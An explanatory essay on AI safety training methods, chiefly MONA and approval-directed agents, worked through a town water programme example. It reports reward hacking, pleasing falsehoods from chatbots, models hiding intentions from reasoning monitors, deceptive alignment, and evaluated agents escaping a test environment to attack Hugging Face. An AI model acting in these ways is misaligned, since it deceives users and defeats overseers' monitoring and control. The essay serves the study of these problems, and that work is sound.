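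Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and with four attempts it always produced an image. The test was deliberately easy, because the doctored pictures were clearly detectable from the models' probabilities. Long texts are harder, since even safe models may rarely agree on them. If two models share 99% of their probability at each word, they may share only about two billionths of it over a 2,000-word plan, and the algorithm would almost never give an answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes returning one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance instead of giving no answer. This is of little use to a town that would rather have the AI ask an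 engineer when the models disagree.

Two other lines of work apply similar caution to different problems. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate sets of human preferences and combines them by a worst-case rule that favours agreement. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers different plausible hypotheses in order to bound the probability that an action will violate a safety rule.

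Another approach is for the agent to ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) measures an agent's success by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This standard is demanding because 10,000 decisions that are each 99.99% safe give only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The aim is for the agent to become nearly as safe as its human mentor while the rate of questions falls to zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone only when its situation is close to one it has already asked about. Designers therefore need a way to measure how close two situations are, which is easier to find for pump pressures than for town budgets.

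### How far an imitator can exceed its models

An imitator can be much faster than the people it copies, and developers can run many copies of it. If the town's engineers need three weeks to write a plan and the AI needs ten minutes, the town can get a separate plan for every district and have an imitation of its best pump specialist check each one. Carey, who studied when quantilizers are useful, thinks this approach makes thinking faster but not better. Carey thinks the same of factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small pieces for many imitated people to answer.

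Imitators can also average out people's errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500, but only with low-temperature sampling, which means nearly always choosing the move to which the model assigned the highest probability.

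Choosing the most common action works like a majority vote. Suppose each engineer picks the best repair 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four worse repairs, each 10% of the time. An imitator that always picks the most common repair will be right every time, while one that samples from its predictions will be right only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator of several experts who contribute equally can never beat the best of them by sampling from its predictions.

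The vote removes only errors that differ between people. If 60% of the engineers postpone valve work in a lean year, the vote postpones it every lean year. A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the games.

Averaging also takes the planner away from the trusted policy. If it makes the 60% choice at each of ten decisions, it follows a sequence of familiar steps that the engineers would produce only 0.6% of the time, a divergence of 5.1 nats. To find better plans than its demonstrators' most common ones, an imitator needs some judgement of which plans are better. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can improve on imitation by using an overseer's approval.

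### Whether a predictor plans like a person

The official trusts the engineers partly because of their habits and sense of duty. An AI that predicts their plans may produce the same plans without anything like those traits. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) makes a general objection of this kind about language models that learn to predict text.

Predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. A person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the two factors, but a system that predicts the text in order must factor the product. It must also work out which mistakes people will make without trying. Yudkowsky compares such a system to an actress who plays you and correctly guesses your errors, which doesn't make her as error-prone as you. Since predicting people is a different and harder task than being one, he thinks it would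 be surprising if the system came to think as people do.

In the comments on the post, a critic answered that human brains also learn to predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise argues that people are predictors at the same level of description as AI systems. Yudkowsky replied to the critic that the post was answering a narrower claim, that training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of its writers. The prime-number example refutes that claim, but it does not show whether a system that predicts people well would act unlike them.

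Another reader argued that text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, because none of the people the system had learned from would have written it. This argument assumes that training produces a system that does what it was rewarded for. Cohen and Hutter examine several ways this assumption could fail.

Yudkowsky suggested that a good predictor must choose what to think about, so it may contain a part that aims to predict accurately, and that this part could seek control of the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest account of what those choices affect therefore ends when the prediction appears, which gives the part no reason to consider acting on the outside world. David Krueger argued that "do this in the best possible way" can be a simpler rule to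 learn than "do this as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that the rule must fit all the records, and that even people's most careful work is easy to distinguish from the best possible.

They are less sure of their reply to the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a system imitates people during training only so that it can later pursue a goal of its own. They argue that the hidden goal's only effect during training is to approve each imitation. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should gradually remove the goal. This depends on how the system is built, and they do not claim it is certain.

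The pessimistic imitator deals with this danger without requiring developers to know what goes on inside a predictor. A deceptive model may predict the engineers perfectly for years and then recommend shutting down the reserve well, but if the imitator has also kept an accurate model, it uses that model's low probability for the action. The ordinary predictors that developers can build today lack this check, and developers usually then train them with rewards, so the finished systems are no longer pure imitators.

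## Rewarding each step by a person's foresight

A planner with a KL limit still optimizes a flawed score, and an imitator has no score to help it find better plans than people's. An AI trained with MONA can do things the engineers wouldn't have thought of, as long as the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, he calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur takes the action he expects Hugh to rate highest. In chess, Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which are not always the moves that win.

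Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might still want such an agent. Arthur predicts most of the ratings, so Hugh can oversee many agents without spending time on each. The imagined Hugh can also use assistants and powerful computers, and think for hours about a choice that the real Hugh would have to make in seconds. Hugh can also judge very small decisions. If he rates which lines of play a chess program should examine, and not just its final moves, the program can become a much better player than he is.

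Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly, and people will soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the error.

However, Hugh's ratings must account for risk. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

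In the discussion of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah said that the idea behind MONA came from Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. MONA is stricter than Christiano's proposal in that its overseer must judge a step without finding out what it led to, whereas Christiano allowed Hugh to use hindsight.

### One training step on the water programme

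Ordinary RL trains each action to raise

reward now + γ · (reward at the next step) + γ² · (reward at the step after) + …,

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains the same action to raise

immediate reward now + approval now.

The immediate reward is whatever the step earns by itself, such as money saved. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps the rest of the task go well. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers often don't need to separate the two, since one rating can cover both.

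The pressure-gauge scheme shows how the two objectives differ. In January the AI can keep or replace the old gauges, and in July it can repair the outlying leaks or stop repairing them. Suppose the official rates each decision when the AI makes it. Keeping the gauges gets 60 points, all for approval. Replacing them gets 55, with 5 for the money saved and 50 for approval. In July the official looks at the gauges before rating the decision. Stopping the repairs gets 30 if the old gauges show low pressure in the outlying districts, but 80 if no gauge shows a problem.

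| January decision | January rating | July decision | July rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep gauges | 60 | Repair leaks | 60 | 120 |
| Keep gauges | 60 | Stop repairs | 30 | 90 |
| Replace gauges | 55 | Repair leaks | 60 | 115 |
| Replace gauges | 55 | Stop repairs | 80 | 135 |

Suppose that before training the AI replaces the gauges half the time, and that in July it repairs the leaks 80% of the time whatever it did in January. With γ = 1, ordinary RL gives the January decisions these values:

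keep: 60 + (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) = 114

replace: 55 + (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80) = 119.

Replacing the gauges is worth 2.5 points more than the average of the two options, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one standard update raises its probability from 50% to about 56%. MONA compares only the January ratings, 60 and 55. This puts replacing the gauges 2.5 points below the average, and the same update lowers its probability from 50% to about 44%.

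Ordinary RL also trains the July decision, and the AI learns that stopping the repairs earns more points once the old gauges have gone. This makes replacing the gauges worth 135 points, against 120 for the best alternative, so training ends with the full scheme. MONA ends with the old gauges in place and the leaks repaired. The official gave the same ratings in both cases and never detected a hack. The results differ only because ordinary RL counts July's rating toward the January decision.

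MONA removes only the incentive to accept a lower rating in January for the sake of a higher one in July. It does not make the July decision safe by itself. If someone else had already removed the gauges, an AI trained with MONA would stop the repairs, because that would earn it 80 points rather than 60. And if the official had given the replacement 65 points in January, two well-rated steps would have led to dry taps even with MONA.

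MONA also requires that approval not depend on observed results. Suppose the official waited until December and then rated the January decision by the pressure recorded over the year. Training would still reward the January decision using only its own rating, but that rating would include the effects of what the AI did in July, so training would again reward replacing the gauges.

### Step ratings under ordinary training

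Researchers were rewarding individual steps before MONA, and called this process supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with outcome supervision on primary-school maths problems. A language model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, and one trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. The first model more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among correct answers, 19.8% of its solutions contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% of the second model's.

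One of the methods in that study was already myopic, because no step got credit for what came after it. The language model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, a reward model trained on people's marks chose the best, and the process repeated from there. The language model then learned to write steps like the chosen ones. Uesato and colleagues also gave a safety argument for such feedback. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction could gain by shifting their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it.

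Other work on process supervision leaves open how training should use the step ratings. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in maths solutions and trained a reward model on them. They used it to pick the best of many complete solutions, and its picks were correct on 78.2% of a set of difficult problems. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. However, their selection was not myopic, since an early step could be chosen because of the steps that followed it.

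Developers who use step ratings in reinforcement learning commonly give earlier steps credit for the ratings of later ones. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), each word of a solution gets credit equal to the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later ones. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes the same calculation and reports that interest in process rewards declined once training on outcomes alone proved very effective. In the water example, this calculation gives the January decision credit for July's rating, as ordinary RL does.

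OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* argues that process supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning in a way people endorse, while outcome supervision may reward an unacceptable process. Farquhar and colleagues reply that process supervision isn't enough if training passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The AI then learns a process that looks good at each step and also leads to high rewards later. That process can include a hack nobody detects.

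Summing the scores can also lead to reward hacking in practice. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with a reward model that scored each step. With summed scores, training collapsed near the start, and the models learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem. Crediting each step with the lowest score from that point on, instead of the sum, greatly reduced the hacking. MONA might not have prevented this, because writing one more preliminary thought is a single-step hack if it scores better than attempting a solution.

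The lowest-score rule still lets a later step's score affect an earlier choice. In the water example, keeping the gauges scores 60 and 60, and replacing them scores 55 and 80, so the rule would keep them by 60 to 55. But if repairing the leaks in July were worth only 50 points, the rule would favour replacing the gauges by 55 to 50, while MONA would still keep them.

Step ratings can also come from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues trained a second reward model by labelling every step according to whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with people's marks for the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Outcome-based ratings therefore did little harm here, but the researchers warn that maths may be unusual. A wrong step seldom helps reach a right answer, whereas manipulating users may well raise their reported satisfaction.

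Chatbot training is often closer to MONA than either kind of maths training is. A person rates a single reply, and training makes highly rated replies more likely without giving them credit for the rest of the conversation. If each reply counts as one step, this is almost MONA with approval as the only reward. MONA extends the method to agents that carry out long tasks, where a step can also earn a reward from the environment, for example by passing a software test.

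### What the theorems guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues prove three results about MONA. The first is about incentives and uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action.

Under ordinary RL, such a path runs from the January decision, through the gauges present in July, to July's rating. The same holds for every later situation and reward, so the AI has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, July's rating is not used to train the January decision, and no arrow leads from that rating to anything that is. The AI therefore has no incentive in January to control later situations or rewards.

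It does have an incentive to control January's approval, for example by describing the replacement misleadingly. The proof also assumes that approval doesn't depend on results, since otherwise an arrow would run from later situations to January's approval. The theorem is about what training rewards, which may differ from the goals an AI acquires.

The second result shows that short-sighted training need not lead to poor long-term plans. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy could earn from situation s onwards. Suppose the approval for an action equals the expected value of V* in the situation that follows. MONA then chooses the action that maximizes

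immediate reward + expected V*(next situation).

This is the Bellman optimality condition, a standard result in the theory of sequential decisions. Any policy that satisfies it in every situation is optimal, so with ideal foresight, MONA does as well as perfect ordinary RL.

"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward that the designers wrote down. In the water example, ideal approval would add the best possible July rating to each January decision, giving 120 for keeping the gauges and 135 for replacing them, so MONA would learn the hack. MONA avoids the hack only if the official approves what seems good for the town, which can differ from what will earn the most points.

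The third result compares MONA with imitation. Let V(s) be the total reward an expert would expect to earn from situation s onwards, and let approval equal the expected V of the next situation. MONA picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus approval. The expert's own action is among the options, so taking MONA's action and then following the expert has at least as high an expected reward as following the expert throughout. The same holds at every later step, so replacing the expert's decisions with MONA's, one at a time, never lowers the expected total.

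Suppose a pump is worn. Replacing it earns 3 points now and leaves the engineers expecting 50 more, while repairing it earns 10 and leaves them expecting 44. Engineers who habitually replace pumps get 53 points, and so does an agent that imitates them perfectly. An agent trained with MONA learns to repair the pump and gets 54. As with ideal foresight, the guarantee covers only the reward as written, so if that reward leaves out the valves, the agent may improve its score in a way that harms them.

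### How large a step and how far ahead

A step ends when the AI receives a reward or a response that it could react to. In a conversation, a step might be one reply, and for an AI that uses websites, it might be one request to a server. MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to use the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. A strongly superhuman system might need very small steps.

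Very small steps have drawbacks too. When a commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked about an AI that operates a computer, Shah said that if each action were as small as clicking a button, he would group perhaps a hundred of them into one step. He would also let the overseer see the screen immediately after the action, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. An inattentive overseer might still approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the AI should be booking a table, but at the next step the overseer would see what had happened and approve going back. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

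Another commenter suggested asking human raters to choose between two possible next steps while AI debaters pointed out the flaws in each. The raters would consider how easy a step was to understand as well as how much progress it made, so they would prefer several steps that each made sense to one large step they could not follow, even if the large step was correct.

Designers can also include rewards from a limited number of future steps in training, which Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. Each step is scored by adding the immediate rewards for that step and the next M steps to the overseer's approval for the step after that. If M is large enough, MONA becomes ordinary RL.

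A fixed window differs from a low discount factor. If the AI makes monthly decisions and γ is 0.9, July's reward still has 53% of its full weight in training the January decision. With a three-month window, training the January decision counts rewards only up to April, so July's has no direct weight.

July's reward can still influence January's decision indirectly. The window for April's decision runs to July, so July's reward shapes what the AI does in April. January's decision then gets credit for rewards that depend on April's behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict but probably milder than those of optimizing over the whole period. Pure MONA has no such link, because each decision depends only on its own reward.

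A longer window usually, but not always, makes an AI more capable and more likely to find multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and one that considers two steps earns −91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the better path by luck, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the worse one.

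A short window cannot rule out hacks that unfold over a longer period. If replacing the gauges happened to earn a high reward in January for some other reason, the AI could do it without looking ahead and then exploit the absence of the old ones in July. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because few harmful strategies that look good in the end are likely to arise by chance.

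### Six ways to construct approval

The overseer's approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the water example they would work like this:

1. The official imagines completing the year's programme personally and approves a step if it would help. Replacing the gauges gets no credit for a trick the official would never carry out. But a brilliant step also gets no credit if the official would not know how to follow it up.
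2. The official estimates how useful the step will be if the AI continues the programme, without seeing what the AI will do. This allows more ambitious plans, because people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have written. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.
3. The official relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders who notice the gauge trick will bet on a high score in December. The official will then reward the trick without knowing that it exists.
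4. The official completes the programme in an accurate simulation, or in reality, and rates the step by the result. The AI can now gain by steering the official. A January report that calls the outlying leaks trivial might lead the official to stop the repairs and complete the hack unknowingly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, hacking returned when a fixed AI model completed the task in this way.
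5. The AI completes the programme in the simulation, and the official rates the step by the result. If the simulation is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. If it is imperfect, the AI at least has no incentive to exploit anything the simulation leaves out.
6. The AI completes the programme in the real town, and the official calculates each step's approval from the final score exactly as ordinary RL would. This is ordinary RL under another name.

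When the official predicts unaided, a step can earn approval only for benefits the official can foresee. When approval is based on a market, a simulation or the real town, a step can also earn it through effects the official doesn't understand. More accurate predictions can therefore make approval less safe. For example, a perfect forecast of December's score would include whatever the AI could gain by removing the gauges, while an official who has never thought of that trick would give it no credit.

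An official could not rate millions of training steps, so developers would have to train a model to predict the ratings. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried several forms of approval in a small grid game where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. One form used two learned classifiers, one to estimate the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the chance that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

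The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. Heath thinks the likely cause is too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, while those in the original experiments lasted about a million. An agent that fails this often has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also needed examples of the hack, and an official who had never thought of the hack could not supply them. Heath did not test approval based on simulated outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to bring hacking back.

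## The case for learning from outcomes and catching the failures

MONA teaches an AI to take only steps whose value a person can see in advance. People who favour learning from outcomes think people are bad at judging this. Engineers with twenty years' experience may still disagree about whether to clean an old water main or replace it, and some of them must be wrong. They can find out who was wrong from a year of pressure readings and burst pipes.

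In an essay quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call a rating given before the result is known "human prejudgement". They argue that an AI trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue, which limits its performance. They want grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment.

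A result is also often easier to judge than the method behind it. Residents can tell whether their taps run without knowing anything about pumps. If the AI finds a strange pumping schedule that keeps every tap running, it earns an outcome reward even if no engineer can explain the schedule. Outcome rewards will sometimes encourage bad behaviour, but people can correct it while the AI's tasks are still too minor for a failure to be disastrous.

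### When outcomes should overrule foresight

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition for step ratings to lead to the best final outcome. In each situation, every top-rated action must also be best for the outcome. The ratings can be far too high or too low without doing damage, as long as no worse action gets the top rating, even in a tie.

Where outcome rewards are available, designers can use people's foresight without being bound by it. The technique is called potential-based shaping. The official estimates the town's prospects after each step, and the AI's reward for the step is the change in that estimate. At the end of the year the estimate returns to zero and the AI receives the actual outcome as a reward. In this example the estimate also starts at zero:

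| January decision | Official's estimate | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the mains | 40 | 80 | 40 − 40 + 80 = 80 |
| Replace the mains | 60 | 70 | 60 − 60 + 70 = 70 |

MONA would teach the AI to replace the mains if it used the estimates as its approval. Ordinary RL with shaping uses the same estimates as early hints, but the hints cancel out by the end of the year, so the AI learns to clean the mains.

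The same cancellation would remove a correct warning. In the pressure-gauge scheme, the official was right to rate replacing the gauges lower, and the later score was wrong. If the official's ratings had been shaping rewards, they would not have changed what the AI finally learned. So the choice between the two methods depends partly on whether people's foresight or the measured outcome is more reliable.

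### Why an early rating can reward a pleasing falsehood

The most direct experimental evidence for waiting comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studies advice. Advice is useful if it leads to a good decision, but someone who rates it immediately can only predict whether it will, and the advice itself influences that prediction.

A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K, the shopper may become 95% sure of it and expect a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the chatbot answers honestly, the shopper buys nothing and expects 0. The lie therefore gets the higher rating if the shopper rates the answer immediately. After delivery, the shopper discovers that the television lacks 8K and the purchase is worth −1, so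 a rating given then favours the honest answer.

Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice would be unethical in some fields. Liang and colleagues instead have a language model simulate what the person does next and what happens as a result, then show the outcome to the rater. The simulation can be inaccurate, but the chatbot has no incentive to distort it as long as the simulator works out the outcome without reading the conversation.

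The researchers tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the shopper had to ask about the features. A larger language model played the shopper, who then bought one product or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $900 scored 0.5.

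The larger model also compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one. For immediate feedback, it chose before learning the result. For hindsight feedback, it first received some information about the result. Each chatbot learned from 10,000 such comparisons. With a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true score of −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something unsuitable, the only result that scores below zero, and would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback lowered the satisfaction rating to 0.41 and raised the true score to 0.18. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the results, the true score was still 0.12.

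Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of two chatbots, one trained on each kind of feedback. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
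| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. Training on immediate feedback about shopping advice also made the model worse at an unrelated task, recognizing false answers to questions. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, whereas the model trained on hindsight feedback scored 58%.

This is strong evidence against relying on the foresight of someone who knows only what the AI has told them. It is weaker evidence against foresight in general, because a rater who could look up the television's resolution would have rejected the lie at once. The official who reads only the AI's one-page summary is in much the same position as the shopper, but an official with an independent engineer's report is not.

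People also need to observe outcomes for long enough before rating them. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as people observe more steps. If rewards have a fixed range and each month counts γ times as much as the month before, observing N further months leaves out at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference between two policies. With γ = 0.9, a year of observation leaves out up to 25%. With γ = 0.99, which suits pipes and valves better, a year leaves out up to 88% and five years up to 54%. A rating given in December would miss most of the harm from valves that seize a decade later.

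*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote users' well-being, describes the same difficulty. The effects that matter come late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers train on substitutes they can measure quickly, such as engagement. Rating each turn favours chatbots that stay agreeable and keep the conversation going. In one reported case, a chatbot kept doing this even after the user had asked for sanity checks and admitted to feeling increasingly stressed. The case supports Liang and colleagues' complaint about early ratings, but developers can seldom train on the outcome that would correct those ratings, the user's well-being over months or years.

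### The objection to hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues classify the pleasing falsehood as a single-step reward hack, which MONA does not prevent. They object to hindsight because, like any approval based on results, it restores the incentive for multi-step hacks.

The shopping chatbot could not do this because its part ended before the purchase. Suppose it advised the shopper for another month and the shopper rated it at the end. It could recommend the wrong television, then blame the broadcaster when the shopper complained about the picture. The late rating would reward both steps. A well-informed rater who judged the recommendation by itself would have given it a low score, whatever the chatbot said later.

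Simulating the result removes some of these opportunities, because the chatbot cannot tamper with real instruments. But the simulation must still include how people act on the advice, and the chatbot can learn to steer them. Farquhar and colleagues saw hacking return when they based approval on what a fixed model did next. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep foresight and deal with pleasing falsehoods by improving oversight, for example by giving the rater the product table.

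Given Liang and colleagues' results, hindsight is the better choice for a chatbot that gives one piece of advice and takes no further part in events. The objection matters for agents that act many times before anyone sees the result, such as the one running the town's water programme.

### What patching requires

Developers deal with most reward hacking by patching, which means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that training no longer encourages it. Farquhar and colleagues set out four conditions for this to work:

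1. Someone notices the failure. In the gauge scheme, the AI has removed the instruments that would have revealed it.
2. A fix exists. Designers must be able to remove the bad behaviour without making the AI useless.
3. Designers can replace the system. This is difficult if the AI controls something that cannot pause for a handover, or if it resists being switched off.
4. There is enough time. The town can correct a bad repair schedule within weeks, but it may discover the seized valves only when a main bursts.

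Using a monitor in training can also make failures harder to notice. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, which a scanner detects. If developers penalize whatever the scanner finds, ordinary RL may teach the agent to disguise the software instead of giving it up. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. If an agent uses ten equally common hacks and the scanner recognizes nine, the scanner catches 90% of the hacking at first. Once training has removed those nine, the scanner catches nothing and the agent looks safe, though it still uses the tenth. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to add the disguise unless the disguise looks useful to the overseer.

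*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reports this effect in real models. When developers built monitors of the models' written reasoning into the training reward, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking. Models that had learned to hack also became more prone to deception and sabotage. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

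An incident at OpenAI in 2026 tested the four conditions. In July, agents that the company was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Staff had noticed an earlier warning sign, but this did not prevent the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a June alert after which staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Rogero adds that OpenAI patched the weaknesses its agents had been exploiting in an internal system, but the agents found a new way to misuse the system within days. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says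 earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The first two conditions held only in part, and Hugging Face did not have enough time. OpenAI does seem to have been able to shut the agents down. The company also said that it had patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it had observed, though some still slip through. That may well be true, but it leaves out any hacks that OpenAI did not observe.

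### Whether the 2025 advice still holds

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could probably detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They advised developers of current systems to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA. In the discussion of their post, Shah added that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind.

They also said the advice would change if models seem capable of copying themselves without human help. Developers should then presume that they will fail to detect or patch some important hacks. Even before then, a developer may need MONA to protect a particular safety property if it cannot accept even a low rate of disguised failures and does not trust its monitor to catch them all.

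Serious reward hacking is no longer rare. Rogero's figures come from organizations other than MIRI, which campaigns on AI risk. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its task attempts on an early version of one software benchmark. The research group Transluce found severe cheating, such as flagrant lies about success, in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions whose records it examined. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

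These figures do not show that developers should switch to MONA. Investigators detected all of these cases, and some kinds of cheating, such as looking up a published answer, may fit inside a single step. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, gives more direct evidence about multi-step hacks. Its agents worked for hours, and several attempts to cheat took 30 to 40 steps or more. Attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (units of text) as honest work on the same task. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, but no exploit earned a reward. Carefully built tests can therefore still stop long hacks, although the researchers doubt that reviewers can keep removing every shortcut in advance.

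The 2025 advice still looks reasonable for work with strong automatic checks and low stakes, but much weaker for agents that work for hours or days and might reach outside systems. The Hugging Face attack is close to the exception that Farquhar and colleagues described, since even rare escapes are unacceptable there and the monitoring proved unreliable. Waiting for more such failures would also delay the practice developers need at giving useful approval. Heath's agent with learned approval seldom completed its task, which suggests that a first attempt may work badly.

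### How often serious failures escape detection

Both sides accept that outcome rewards produce some failures and that people catch some of them. Learning from outcomes is worth the added risk if

extra value per plan > f · u · H,

where f is the rate of serious failures that MONA would have prevented, u is the share of them that escape detection until it is too late, and H is the average harm from each one that escapes.

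Suppose learning from outcomes makes each of the town's plans worth $50,000 more, but one plan in 50 contains such a failure. If each uncaught failure costs $5 million, the town gains as long as it catches more than half of the failures in time. If each costs $500 million, it must catch more than 99.5% to gain.

Developers can't work out u by counting the failures that people have found. They could plant known failures and record how many their monitors catch, or have two teams audit the same work independently. If one team finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, then the second team found 60% of the first team's failures. If it also found 60% of all failures, there are 50 in total, and the two teams together missed four. This estimate is too low if some failures are hard for both teams to see, which is likely for hacks that training has selected because people don't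 notice them. Developers could also train one agent on outcomes and another with MONA, then compare how often their work goes wrong in later use. This could reveal a difference even if nobody had recognized any single failure as a hack, but it would miss harms that appear after the comparison ends.

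## Does a small divergence keep harmful plans unlikely?

A developer who trains an AI on outcomes can also limit its KL divergence from a base policy, in the hope that serious failures become too rare to matter. Whether this works depends on the probability, b, that the base policy gives to a harmful plan. The AI needs a divergence of ln(1/b) nats to choose that plan every time. Ten nats are enough for a plan the base policy would choose once in 22,000 times, and 20 nats are enough for one it would choose once in 485 million.

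The town's engineers might never shut down the reserve well, but the limit is on divergence from a model trained to imitate them. That model may assign the shutdown a probability far above either of those figures.

### Why closeness does not carry over

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, as Cohen and colleagues prove. The triangle inequality is the rule that if one village is within a mile of a second, and the second is within a mile of a third, the first is within two miles of the third. Because KL divergence breaks this rule, a planner identical to a copy that predicts the engineers well can still have infinite divergence from the engineers, if the copy ever does something they never do.

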